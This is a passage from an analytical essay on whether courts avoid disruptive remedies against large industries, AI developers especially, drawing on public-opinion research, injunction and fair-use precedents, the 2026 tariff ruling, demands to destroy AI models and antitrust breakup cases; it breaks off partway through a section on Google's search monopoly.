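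Clark tested the theory on every bill to curb the Court introduced in Congress from 1877 to 2006. When Congress was hostile, the Court struck down federal laws less often. There is less evidence that these bills reflect public anger, because few polls about the Court exist for most of that period, but Clark found a positive correlation between the bills and public anger where polls do exist. Hostility could also rise after the Court has struck down several laws, in which case the number struck down might have fallen anyway. Merrill, Conway and Ura reached a similar conclusion for the Roberts Court in *Confidence and Constraint*, using models that linked public opinion of the Court directly to its willingness to strike down federal laws.

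Smithey's *Strategic Activism* lists retreats by the Court after the Civil War, during the New Deal and in the McCarthy era, each at a time when the justices faced threats to the Court's power. The best known is the Court's turn in 1937 toward accepting economic regulation, after Franklin Roosevelt's landslide re-election. The election could have influenced the justices, but Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Court could not have, because they cast the crucial votes in a minimum-wage case in December 1936, before he announced it.

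Other researchers look at public mood, a measure of how liberal or conservative Americans want policy to be in general. Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Does Public Opinion Influence the Supreme Court? Possibly Yes (But We're Not Sure Why)*, analyzed decisions case by case and found the Court more likely to decide in a liberal direction when the mood was liberal, and in a conservative direction when it was conservative. They didn't know why. This is another example of behavioral equivalence, since the Court's decisions would look the same whether the justices were bending to the public or reacting to the same events as the public.

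Casillas, Enns and Wohlfarth (2011), in *How Public Opinion Constrains the U.S. Supreme Court*, tried to separate these explanations by estimating how far the events that shaped the public mood had also shifted the justices' own attitudes, then controlling for that shift. Public mood still had a substantial effect. This is the best evidence for direct influence, but it depends on how accurate the control is, because researchers can observe a justice's private attitudes only through votes and writings.

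The effect was strongest in cases that drew little public attention. That is odd if justices fear a backlash, and it conflicts with Hall's study of the same Court, which found justices freest in minor cases and most constrained in important ones that officials outside the courts must carry out. Bryan (2014), in *Vox Populi Vox Curiae*, found that justices responded to public opinion in the most visible parts of their work but largely ignored it when they created or applied legal rules. If so, public opinion might affect who wins a famous AI case without affecting the legal rule that later cases follow.

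Public opinion seems likely to have a modest influence on courts. *Is the US Supreme Court a Driver of Social Change* (Harris, 2019) reviewed 121 pieces of research and concluded that both public opinion and interest groups influence the Court. In AI cases, those groups include the industry itself.

### The Gold Clause Cases

Economic rulings are a harder test, because a court may have to choose between following the law as it reads it and avoiding a result that would upset the whole economy. The Supreme Court came close to that choice in February 1935. Many bonds contained a gold clause, a promise to repay in gold coin of a fixed weight or its equivalent, which protected lenders against a fall in the dollar. Congress cancelled these clauses in 1933, and the government then raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. A lender who could enforce the clause would have collected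 $1.69 for every dollar owed.

Gold clauses are commonly estimated to have covered about $100 billion of public and private debt. Enforcing them all would have cost borrowers about another $69 billion, roughly a year of national output at the depth of the Depression. In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad*, the Court voted 5–4 to uphold the cancellation of gold clauses in private debts. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote openly of the "dislocation of the domestic economy" that would follow if debtors had to pay $1.69 for each dollar owed while collecting their own revenue in ordinary dollars.

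The cancellation was harder to defend for the government's own bonds. John Perry held a $10,000 bond that the United States had sold during the First World War and asked for $16,931.25. In *Perry v. United States*, Hughes concluded that Congress had no power to break the government's own promise. The four dissenters agreed on that point, so eight of the nine justices thought the cancellation invalid for federal bonds. Perry still won nothing. Hughes reasoned that Congress could lawfully forbid people to keep or export gold coin, so a bondholder paid in gold would have had to exchange it for dollars at the official rate. Perry had therefore shown no loss of buying power, and extra payment would have unjustly enriched him.

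Roosevelt had prepared a radio speech announcing that he would not carry out an adverse decision, but he never had to deliver it. Congress later closed the courts to further claims of this kind. *Perry* is the clearest early example of a court finding a serious violation and ordering no remedy, but several motives could explain the outcome. Hughes had a legal reason to deny a remedy, since a plaintiff in a contract case normally has to prove a loss. The opinion in *Norman* shows that the majority was concerned about economic damage, and the justices could guess that the president might resist even if they knew nothing of the speech. Protecting the Court's standing and protecting the economy favored the same result, because far more voters owed money than held gold bonds.

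### The emergency tariffs

In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under a 1977 emergency powers law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Small businesses and a group of states sued. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the law does not allow the president to impose tariffs. The government had warned of the stakes, citing projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and that trade agreements reached in reliance on them could be worth $15 trillion.

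Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues counted that warning against the government. Under what they call the major questions doctrine, a president who claims power over a matter of great economic importance needs clear authority from Congress, so the high stakes made them more skeptical. Three other justices reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute. The doctrine concerns powers that the executive branch claims under statutes, so it does not directly help or harm a private company that has broken the law. It could still help AI companies if a federal agency tried to regulate them under an old, vaguely worded law.

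The majority did not address refunds. Fortune's *Brett Kavanaugh warns of mess to come* (2026) reported that the Treasury had collected more than $133 billion under the emergency law by December 2025, and quoted Justice Kavanaugh's prediction in dissent that refunds were "likely to be a 'mess'". According to SCOTUSblog, the government had earlier promised refunds, with interest, to the small businesses that brought the challenge and later to others who sued in the trade court. After the ruling, Trump said the matter might take two years to litigate.

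Richard Eaton, the trade court judge in charge of the tariff refund cases, ruled in March that every importer who had paid was entitled to a refund, and ordered universal refunds the next month. By August the government had paid back more than $115 billion of the $166 billion at issue, according to *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026). Thousands of importers were still waiting, many of them small firms that had run into technical errors or lacked lawyers. The government is appealing, and argues in a filing that Supreme Court precedent bars an order covering importers who never sued, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*. Eaton certified a class action on October 8, and on November 10 the class's lawyers asked for an order covering all of the more than 330,000 importers.

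The Court ruled against the president on a central economic policy and left the costly question of refunds to a lower court, yet most of the money has been returned. The Court's silence on refunds resembles the narrow rulings we would expect from judges avoiding disruption. But the Supreme Court often leaves such details to lower courts, and in this case a trial judge then chose the broadest remedy available.

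The tariff case doesn't show that judges ignore disruption, because the ruling was less disruptive than the sums involved suggest. Kavanaugh noted that the president could reimpose most or all of the tariffs under other statutes, though the majority pointed to those statutes' limits. Refunds moved money from the Treasury to businesses. The tariffs had also become unpopular with voters worried about the cost of living, so striking them down posed less risk to the Court's standing than striking down a popular policy would have.

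### What Americans think of AI

Concern about AI crosses party lines. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults taken in late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Eight percent said it was developing too slowly. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

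Polls by both Pew Research Center and YouGov show public concern about AI. In February, 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, while 19 percent thought the pace was about right, according to Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a late May poll covered in YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents were worried. More adults expect AI to harm them and society than to help, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

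These figures suggest that awarding damages against an AI company, or ordering it to make a product safer, would do a court's reputation little harm and might improve it. They also strengthen the point that justices who want to avoid a fight with Congress would uphold laws restricting AI, since such laws would probably be popular. But a poll about the pace of a technology doesn't measure how people would react to losing a product. Pew found that about one in four adults use chatbots daily, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that use was rising while opinion worsened. Someone who wants AI to slow down could still be furious to lose an assistant they use at work every morning. A court concerned about public support, like one concerned about users, therefore has reason to prefer damages to a shutdown.

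The research on public mood doesn't apply neatly to AI either, because it uses a scale from liberal to conservative, and worry about AI is common at both ends. Judges would need some other signal of what the public wants. Clark's model suggests they might get it from politicians, since attacks on the courts by members of both parties for protecting AI companies would be hard to dismiss as partisan bluffing.

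Public opinion could influence elected state judges more directly, and they will decide some of the injury claims against AI companies. Epstein and Knight cite research showing that state voters unseat incumbent judges at higher rates than they unseat members of Congress. A judge who faces an election therefore has a personal reason to avoid looking soft on a distrusted company. Federal judges and state judges who never face voters do not have that reason. Researchers have rarely studied whether public opinion affects state judges in ordinary business and injury cases, so it is unclear how strong this pressure is.

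### Elites and markets

In *Why the Supreme Court Cares About Elites, Not the American People* (2010), Lawrence Baum and Neal Devins object that justices care much less about the general public than about the people whose respect they want, including other judges, law professors, journalists and members of their own social circles. Most Americans can't name many of the Court's decisions, and a justice with life tenure doesn't need their votes. On this view, 64 percent of the public could be uneasy about AI without any judge feeling much pressure.

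Cases where elite and popular opinion differed can help test which of them influences courts. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed a Connecticut city to take private homes for an economic development project. The editorial pages of The New York Times and The Washington Post approved, but surveys found that more than 80 percent of Americans opposed the ruling, and more than 40 states later changed their eminent domain laws. Public opposition didn't stop the five justices in the majority, but they also had older precedents on their side, so it is unclear whether elite approval influenced them.

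The objection has force, but it implies mild rulings for AI companies only if elites side with them, and elites are split. Investors and many business leaders have large stakes in AI, and the federal government has filed in court in support of OpenAI. Some newspapers, whose coverage shapes judges' reputations, are suing AI companies over copyright. Authors and law professors are divided. A judge who wanted only the approval of respected people would find many of them on either side of a large AI case.

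Market pressure is easier to see in the record, and the two economic cases suggest when it matters. The sums in the tariff case were huge, but they did not sway six justices, because the government stood to lose the money, businesses stood to gain it, and the president had other ways to impose tariffs. In the 1935 gold clause dispute, the loss would have fallen immediately on railroads, homeowners and other borrowers, and the challenged policy had no obvious substitute. Judges appear to give more weight to who would bear a loss, and whether anyone could soften it, than to its size. A large damages award against a single AI developer looks more like the tariff refunds. An order that made the standard way of training models unlawful for everyone would look more like the gold clause dispute, because investors, cloud providers and business customers would all be exposed.

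## Legal rules that let judges weigh economic harm

When the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of private gold clauses in 1935, Chief Justice Hughes discussed in his opinion the damage that enforcing them would do to the economy. Judges in ordinary lawsuits often discuss economic damage too, under rules that require them to estimate the harm an order would cause, and a higher court can check their reasoning. But the rules don't always favor the defendant, and some companies have lost whole lines of business under them.

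### A cement plant and its neighbors

Injunctions come from equity, a branch of English law that gave judges discretion to fit an order to the circumstances. By the 1960s New York's courts had largely given up that discretion in pollution cases. If a factory unlawfully interfered with its neighbors' use of their land, which the law calls a nuisance, and the harm was more than trivial, the court ordered it to stop. In 1913 the state's highest court issued such an order against a pulp mill worth more than $1 million, although the farmer downstream had lost very little.

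The same court abandoned the rule in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), a dispute over a cement plant near Albany that sent dirt, smoke and vibration onto neighboring land. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there. The trial court put the permanent damage to all the plaintiffs' land at $185,000, about 0.4 percent of that investment. Judge Bergan wrote that the whole court wanted to avoid closing the plant at once and disagreed only about how. One option was to order a halt in 18 months unless the company found a way to control the dust. Bergan rejected this because nobody in the cement industry had a solution, and if none appeared in time, a court would be "hard put to close down this one cement plant". Instead, the court granted an injunction that would end once the company paid for the permanent damage. After that, neither the neighbors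 nor anyone who bought their land could sue over the dust again.

Judge Jasen dissented, calling this "licensing a continuing wrong". He argued that the company would have no reason to clean up once it had paid, and that it had known about the neighbors when it opened the plant in 1962. Bergan thought that the prospect of paying damages would push cement makers to do research, and that public agencies could still act. The company ended up paying more than first estimated. Three years later, in *Kinley v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1973), Judge Kane upheld $140,000 in permanent damages and $35,000 for earlier harm in one of the remaining cases, which together nearly equaled the original estimate for all the plaintiffs. The damages were still small compared with the value of the $45 million plant, which stayed open.

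Bergan's point about the industry would help AI companies. If every developer trains models the same way and no one knows another way that works, a judge will find it hard to single out one developer.

A closer parallel is already in court. In May 2026 the NAACP and environmental groups asked a judge to stop dozens of gas turbines that power xAI's data centers near Memphis until the company has permits and pollution controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026). The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June. In its filing, quoted in Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*, it called the request a threat to "American national, economic, and energy security". On October 30 the judge refused to dismiss the suit, according to Earthjustice, which represents the plaintiffs.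 The plaintiffs also want the judge to make xAI install the best available pollution controls, a middle course that Bergan lacked because the cement company had already installed the most modern equipment on the market.

### The copper smelters

In *Madison v. Ducktown Sulphur, Copper & Iron Co.* (1904), local farmers asked the Tennessee Supreme Court for an injunction against two copper smelters in Ducktown, Tennessee, whose fumes killed trees and crops for miles around. The court awarded damages but refused the injunction. The farmers' land was worth less than $1,000 in all, while the companies' property was worth nearly $2 million, and the court thought closing the smelters would drive more than 10,000 people from their homes. The companies later lost to another plaintiff over the same fumes.

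The fumes also crossed the border into Georgia, which sued the companies in the US Supreme Court. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1907), Justice Holmes wrote that a state has an interest in its land and air whoever owns them, and that it should not lightly be required to give up that interest for money. The Court would accept the possible disaster to people elsewhere if Georgia insisted on its rights. It gave the companies time to finish the equipment they were building and said that Georgia could have an injunction if the fumes continued. Neither smelter closed, because the companies learned to capture the gas and sold it as sulfuric acid.

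A state attorney general might therefore have a stronger claim to an injunction against an AI company than a private plaintiff with the same complaint. The copper companies also had a technical fix available, and a judge is more likely to order a company to stop if it can fix the problem and resume operating.

### Patents before and after *eBay*

A patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from using an invention, and until 2006 courts almost always enforced that right with an injunction. Kodak began selling instant cameras in 1976, and Polaroid, which had created the market for them, sued. In 1985 a federal judge in Boston found that Kodak had infringed Polaroid's patents and ordered it to stop making and selling instant cameras and film. The judge acknowledged that customers would be left with useless cameras and that Kodak's employees would suffer, but thought Kodak had taken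 a calculated risk. An appeals court refused to suspend the order, and Kodak left the business in January 1986. Owners of roughly 16 million Kodak cameras could no longer buy film for them.

*Polaroid v. Kodak* is the clearest American example of an injunction that shut down a large line of business. But the injunction did not threaten Kodak's survival, because instant cameras were a sideline for a company that sold ordinary film around the world. Customers could still buy instant cameras from Polaroid.

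Research In Motion (RIM), which made the BlackBerry, a phone that many officials and executives relied on for email, came close to the same fate. NTP, a small Virginia firm that owned patents on wireless email, won a jury verdict against RIM in 2002, and the judge ordered RIM to stop selling and running the service in the United States. The order would have cut off millions of subscribers, including members of Congress, according to IEEE Spectrum's *RIM v. NTP, Yet Again*, but a stay kept the service going while RIM appealed.

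When the appeals ran out, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view in a lawsuit it is not a party to. NTP had already offered to spare government users, but RIM had no simple way to identify the 50,000 to 200,000 federal employees who used BlackBerrys. The department therefore asked for a 90-day delay to compile a list, according to *BlackBerry® — an essential government service* (Diaz, 2005). By February 2006 the list covered 138 agencies, including the CIA and the FBI, according to JURIST's *DOJ asks judge to exempt government from possible BlackBerry shutdown* (2006). The department also said there might be a wider public interest in the service, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. An exemption for officials might have hurt RIM, though, because the judge could then have ordered a shutdown that affected only other customers.

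Judge James Spencer hinted that he would grant the injunction against RIM, according to Pinsent Masons' *BlackBerry dispute settles for $612.5 million*. RIM settled for $612.5 million on March 3, 2006, and its shares rose 19 percent after hours (Svensson, 2006, *BlackBerry reaches settlement in patent dispute*). Investors had evidently feared a shutdown more than the cost of settling.

About ten weeks later, the Supreme Court removed much of the threat that had forced RIM to pay. MercExchange, which held a patent on an electronic marketplace, had won a verdict against eBay. The trial judge refused an injunction, and the appeals court reversed, applying its general rule that infringers must stop. In *eBay v. MercExchange*, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reprints in full, Justice Thomas rejected the general rule and held that a plaintiff who wants a permanent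 injunction has to show four things:

- it has suffered an irreparable injury;
- money and other legal remedies cannot make up for that injury;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction;
- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

The third and fourth factors let a judge count losses to a company and its customers. But Thomas also faulted the trial judge for suggesting that an owner willing to license a patent could never show irreparable harm. A university researcher, for example, might prefer licensing to manufacturing and still deserve an injunction.

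Justice Kennedy, in a concurrence joined by three other justices, wrote that firms that own patents mainly to collect fees can use the threat of a shutdown to charge far more than a small component is worth. For these firms, he added, money damages may be enough. NTP's position against RIM fit this description. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by two colleagues, wrote that courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases since the early 1800s and that there were reasons for this tradition.

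When a judge refuses an injunction, the infringement continues, so judges began to set royalties for future use. In *Paice v. Toyota*, a jury found that Toyota's hybrid cars infringed a patent. The judge declined to stop sales and set a royalty of $25 per car, which rose to about $98 after an appeals court demanded a better explanation. In effect, the court gave Toyota a license without the patent owner's consent. Law professor Christopher Seaman reviewed 218 decisions from the seven and a half years after *eBay* and found in 2016 that judges still granted about 72 percent of requests for permanent injunctions. They granted 16 percent of requests from firms that existed to license and enforce patents and 80 percent of requests from other plaintiffs.

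### Public benefit as a reason to find no violation

A plaintiff who proves liability but is denied an injunction usually still gets money, whereas a plaintiff can get nothing if the judge counts public benefit when deciding liability. Copyright law allows this through fair use, a defense that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors in deciding whether it applies, and the fourth is the effect on the market for the original.

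In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court applied the fair use defense to about 11,500 lines of code that Google had copied from the Java programming language for its Android phones. Oracle, which owned the Java copyrights, had sought billions of dollars and received nothing. Justice Breyer wrote for a 6–2 majority that courts should compare the money an owner is likely to lose with the copying's benefits to the public. He noted that programmers had spent years learning the Java commands and reasoned that enforcing the copyright would let Oracle control the new programs they could write with those commands. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that Google had ruined Oracle's market. He pointed out that Amazon had used Android's availability to negotiate a 97.5 percent discount from Oracle.

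Breyer treated the programmers' investment much as Wilf-Townsend expects judges to treat reliance on AI. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the cases against OpenAI, applies the ruling to AI training and argues that the public benefits far outweigh any competitive harm to newspapers. Part of that argument is doubtful because Breyer asked whether the benefits relate to copyright's concern with creative expression, so national security and economic growth should not count on their own. The department replies that these interests often overlap with creative ones. Breyer also stressed that the copied code was functional and further from the core of copyright than most programs, whereas news articles and novels are close to it.

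The Court had been less receptive in *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001). Freelance writers sued the Times and others over databases that included their articles without permission. The defendants warned that a ruling for the writers would leave gaps in the electronic record of history. The Court found infringement anyway, refused to let speculation about future harm shrink authors' rights, and added that an injunction need not follow. A court worried about disrupting the AI industry could likewise find that training infringes and address the disruption at the remedy stage.

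### Delay as a legal tool

Judges can also weigh disruption when deciding whether to stay an order, which means putting it on hold, during an appeal. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a federal court considers how likely the appeal is to succeed, whether the losing side would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect other parties, and the public interest. A stay kept BlackBerry running for about two years, while Kodak's instant camera business ended because it was denied one.

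When a court finds that a federal agency made a rule unlawfully, it normally cancels the rule, but it can also send the rule back to the agency and leave it in force while the agency fixes it. Since a 1993 decision by the appeals court in Washington, D.C., judges making this choice have considered how serious the legal defects are and how disruptive cancellation would be. In 2008 the same court struck down a federal rule on power-plant pollution that crossed state lines, then reinstated it a few months later because cancelling it would have worsened air quality. The rule stayed in force until the end of 2014. Critics object that the governing statute tells courts to "set aside" unlawful rules and gives them no power to keep one. A court could use this approach to keep AI medical tools in hospitals after an agency approved them through an unlawful shortcut, or to keep an unlawful restriction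 on AI in force.

### The size of the industry and the fit of the remedy

Do these rules give large industries special protection? In 1986 the appeals judge Richard Posner reduced the choice about a preliminary injunction to a formula. P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Both count only harm that a later award of money could not repair. The judge should grant the injunction if

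P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

which is the same as P > Hd / (Hp + Hd). Suppose a publisher faces $50 million of irreparable harm. If the injunction would cost a start-up $50 million, the publisher needs a better than 50 percent chance of winning. If it would cost an AI giant $5 billion, the publisher needs about 99 percent. Few judges use the formula literally, but they do weigh the same things, and the arithmetic shows that a larger defendant can be harder to stop even if its conduct is identical.

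The defendant's size stops mattering if the plaintiffs' harm grows in proportion to its own. If each side stands to lose $5 billion, the threshold returns to 50 percent. When one person sues over a product that millions use, the court weighs only that person's harm against the harm to the company's whole business. A class action or a state's lawsuit adds more harm to the plaintiffs' side.

In the injunction cases, however, the size of the loss was a poor guide to the result.

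| Case | Cost of stopping | Could money replace what the plaintiff lost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Madison* (1904) | Two smelters and the homes of 10,000 people | Yes, for small farms | Damages only |
| *Tennessee Copper* (1907) | The same two smelters | No, for a state's forests and air | Injunction allowed, after time to install equipment |
| *Boomer* (1970) | A $45 million plant and 300 jobs | Yes, for loss of land value | Injunction that ended on payment |
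| *Polaroid v. Kodak* (1985) | Kodak's instant-camera business | No, for a rival's exclusive market | Injunction, and the business closed |
| *Paice v. Toyota* (2006) | Sales of hybrid cars | Yes, for a firm that licensed its patents | Court-set royalty |

Whether money could replace the loss predicts every result in the table, while the cost of stopping predicts few of them. BlackBerry fits less well, since NTP mainly wanted money and still came close to getting an injunction, but that was under the old rule. Other remedies also have to fit the wrong. Antitrust judges look for a link between the illegal conduct and the market power before ordering a breakup, and the Constitution bars punitive damages far out of proportion to the harm.

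One reason to doubt the table, though, is that a judge who dreads closing a plant can more easily persuade herself that money can adequately replace clean air. Jasen thought the majority in *Boomer* had done something like this when it treated the dust as a loss of land value, although the same particles endangered public health.

### Orders to destroy an AI model

The Copyright Act contains a remedy harsher than an ordinary injunction. Under section 503(b), a final judgment "may order the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of the molds, film negatives and other articles that could be used to reproduce them (FindLaw, *17 U.S.C. § 503*).

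In its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in June, The New York Times asks for the destruction of all GPT or other language models and training sets that incorporate the newspaper's work. When the Times first made this request in 2023, about 100 million people used ChatGPT each week, and a commentary in Local News Matters warned that losing both the models and the data would keep OpenAI from rebuilding. All parties asked for summary judgment in early September 2026, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Elsevier and other publishers sued Meta in May over its Llama models and want infringing copies destroyed, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported.

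Before ordering a model destroyed, a court would have to find that the company infringed a copyright, and a fair use defense could defeat that claim. The court would then have to decide whether the statute covers the model. A folder of copied articles is plainly a set of copies, but a model consists of numbers that its developer adjusted during training. The Times alleges that the GPT models memorized its articles. If so, a judge could treat the model as a copy, or as an article that can reproduce one, like a film negative. If the model can't reproduce the articles, the argument for destroying it is much weaker.

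Even then, the judge could refuse to order destruction. In *eBay*, the Supreme Court relied partly on the word "may" in the patent and copyright provisions on injunctions, and section 503(b) contains the same word. The Court has not applied the four-factor test to destruction, but a trial judge would probably weigh similar factors.

The US Department of Justice argues that any remedy must go no further than giving the plaintiffs complete relief, and cites *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited orders that protect people who have not sued. On this view, a "tiny sliver" of outputs that reproduce articles could not justify cutting off a model's other uses. The plaintiffs could answer that some relief cannot be divided. The Court's example in *CASA* was a neighbor's loud music, which a judge cannot order turned down for one plaintiff without quieting it for the whole street.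 If a developer cannot remove one newspaper's articles from a finished model, the judge must either order the model replaced or leave the articles in it. The judge could still award money. Publishers that license their archives to AI developers make that easier, because their deals help put a price on the loss.

Early rulings point toward damages rather than injunctions. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused music publishers a preliminary injunction that would have restricted the data Anthropic uses for training, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. The publishers made broad claims of harm to reputation and markets, but they needed to show specific harm from the training itself that money could not repair, as Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*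 explains. The judge did not decide whether training was fair use, so the publishers could still win damages.

Companies have deleted models under government orders, but those models were minor. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures. In 2022, it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built from children's data. Both companies agreed to the terms in settlements, so no judge had to weigh the loss of a product with millions of dependent users.

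Work for the government could also protect a model from an injunction. According to a note in the official text of the copyright statutes at GovInfo, courts cannot issue an injunction against an infringement for which the federal government is liable. This can include copying by a contractor on the government's behalf and with its consent, in which case the copyright owner can only claim money from the government. In the OpenAI cases, the Justice Department said it was not claiming that the government had authorized the copying.

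An order to withdraw a model because it injures people would be easier to justify than one that protects a copyright. Money can't repair a death or serious illness, so the first two *eBay* factors would favor the plaintiffs. But a redesign might remove the danger with less disruption to users, and a judge would probably order the redesign first.

In a copyright case, the judge could follow *Tennessee Copper* and set a deadline. She could give a developer a year to replace its model with one trained on licensed or public-domain text, and order the old one destroyed when the year ends. Users would keep the service in the meantime. This works only if the developer can build a good replacement without the disputed text. If it can't, the judge faces Bergan's problem, because the whole industry has no other method and she may not be willing to enforce the deadline.

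## Breakup cases from Standard Oil to Google

Breakup orders come mainly from antitrust law. Since 1911 the US government has sought them against the country's dominant oil, steel, telephone, software and internet companies. Several of these cases reached the remedy stage, where it is easier to detect whether a court is avoiding a disruptive ruling.

The main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 prohibits monopolization. A company can lawfully hold a monopoly that it won with a better product, but it violates section 2 when it gains or keeps one by shutting rivals out.

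### Oil and steel

When Standard Oil's case reached the Supreme Court in 1911, the company refined about two-thirds of the country's oil, down from around 90 percent at its peak. A trial court had found that it broke the Sherman Act by combining dozens of once-separate firms under one New Jersey holding company. The court had ordered the holding company to distribute its shares in the subsidiaries to its own shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the order, and the trust was split into 34 companies.

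The justices worried about disruption and dealt with it through timing. The trial court had given Standard Oil 30 days to split up and had forbidden its companies to trade oil across state lines until they did. Chief Justice White extended the deadline to at least six months and lifted the trading ban, because a halt by such large suppliers could seriously harm the public. The split hardly disturbed customers. Refineries kept running, and shareholders held the same assets in 34 pieces, which soon rose in value. John D. Rockefeller still owned about a quarter of each piece, so competition among them developed slowly. Two weeks later, in a similar case against American Tobacco, the Court said that judges should carry out antitrust remedies with "as little injury as possible to the interest of the general public".

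U.S. Steel was the first American company with more than $1 billion in capital, and it made about half the country's steel when the government sued to dissolve it in 1911. The Supreme Court ruled for the company four to three in 1920. Justice McKenna reasoned that U.S. Steel had never achieved a monopoly, since it had needed its rivals' cooperation to control prices and had given up that practice before the suit. He wrote that the law does not make mere size an offense, and that dissolving the company would put the public at risk and might seriously damage foreign trade.

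Justice Day, in dissent, thought that the company's founders had plainly defied the law and that the majority was sparing the company because of its importance to trade. "I know of no public policy which sanctions a violation of the law," he wrote. McKenna's finding of no monopoly was enough to decide the case, so he did not need to discuss the harm dissolution might do to trade. That he raised it anyway suggests the concern may have influenced the majority's view of whether U.S. Steel had broken the law.

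### AT&T and the Defense Department

AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone companies, the main long-distance network, and Western Electric, which made its equipment. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from the rest. Western Electric was also a major military contractor, and defense officials pressed the Justice Department to end the case gently. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge signs and can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric, agreed to stay out of most businesses other than regulated telephone service, and licensed its existing patents to others, mostly for free. No judge had ruled on liability, so the executive branch was responsible for the mild result.

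The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974 and asked for a breakup. AT&T was by then the largest company in the world, with about a million employees, and served roughly four in five American telephones. The government argued that the company used its control of local lines to keep rivals out of long-distance service and equipment sales. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told senators that the country's strategic forces depended on AT&T's network, and urged the Justice Department to drop the suit. William Baxter, who ran the department's antitrust division, refused.

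That September, after the government had presented its evidence, AT&T asked Judge Harold Greene to dismiss the case. He declined, and wrote that the evidence showed several kinds of violations over a long period. Four months later AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. On January 1, 1984, they became seven regional companies, which together took about three-quarters of AT&T's assets.

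Nearly every household, hospital and military base in the country depended on AT&T, so it was more entrenched than any AI developer is now. Greene's refusal to dismiss the suit is good evidence that a trial judge can resist warnings of disruption, even from the Secretary of Defense. But the settlement spared him the hardest decision, whether to impose a breakup over AT&T's objections. He approved one that the company had accepted and supervised the decree until Congress replaced it in 1996.

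### Microsoft and the causation standard

Microsoft was among the most valuable companies in the world when Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered it split in two in June 2000. One company would have kept the Windows operating system, which ran on more than 90 percent of comparable personal computers, and the other would have taken Office and other applications. Jackson had found that Microsoft protected Windows by closing off the channels through which the Netscape browser and the Java programming technology reached users. Either might have helped programs run on any operating system, making Windows easier to replace.

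The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the central finding of liability in 2001 but vacated the breakup. Jackson had held no evidentiary hearing on remedies and had not adequately explained his choice. He had also discussed the case privately with reporters, so the court sent it to a different judge. The new Bush administration dropped the government's request for a breakup before that judge could consider it, and the case ended with conduct rules, which the appeals court upheld in 2004.

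The 2001 decision also set the causation standard that later governed the Google search case. To prove liability, the government only has to show that the illegal conduct "reasonably appears capable" of having contributed significantly to the monopoly. The judges called this test "edentulous", meaning toothless, but accepted it because no one can reconstruct how a market would have developed without the illegal conduct, and a stricter test would encourage monopolists to crush rivals early. A breakup, however, requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the monopoly.

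A government can therefore prove liability but fail to win a breakup on the same evidence. A mild remedy after a serious finding does not necessarily show that a judge feared disruption, because the causation standard would lead to such outcomes even if no judge did.

Older Supreme Court rulings made it harder for companies to avoid strong remedies. In 1961, in a case over the chemical company du Pont's unlawful acquisition of a large block of General Motors stock, the Court held that even severe economic hardship could not excuse a company from a divestiture needed to restore competition. In 1968 it told a trial judge to consider stronger measures against United Shoe Machinery because ten years under a milder decree had not restored competition.

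### Google's search engine and Chrome

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in web search and in the text ads alongside search results. Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default, under contracts that were exclusive in practice even where they had no explicit exclusivity terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). The payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021. Google's share of US searches grew from 80 percent in 2009 to 89 percent in 2020, and was nearly 95 percent on mobile devices.

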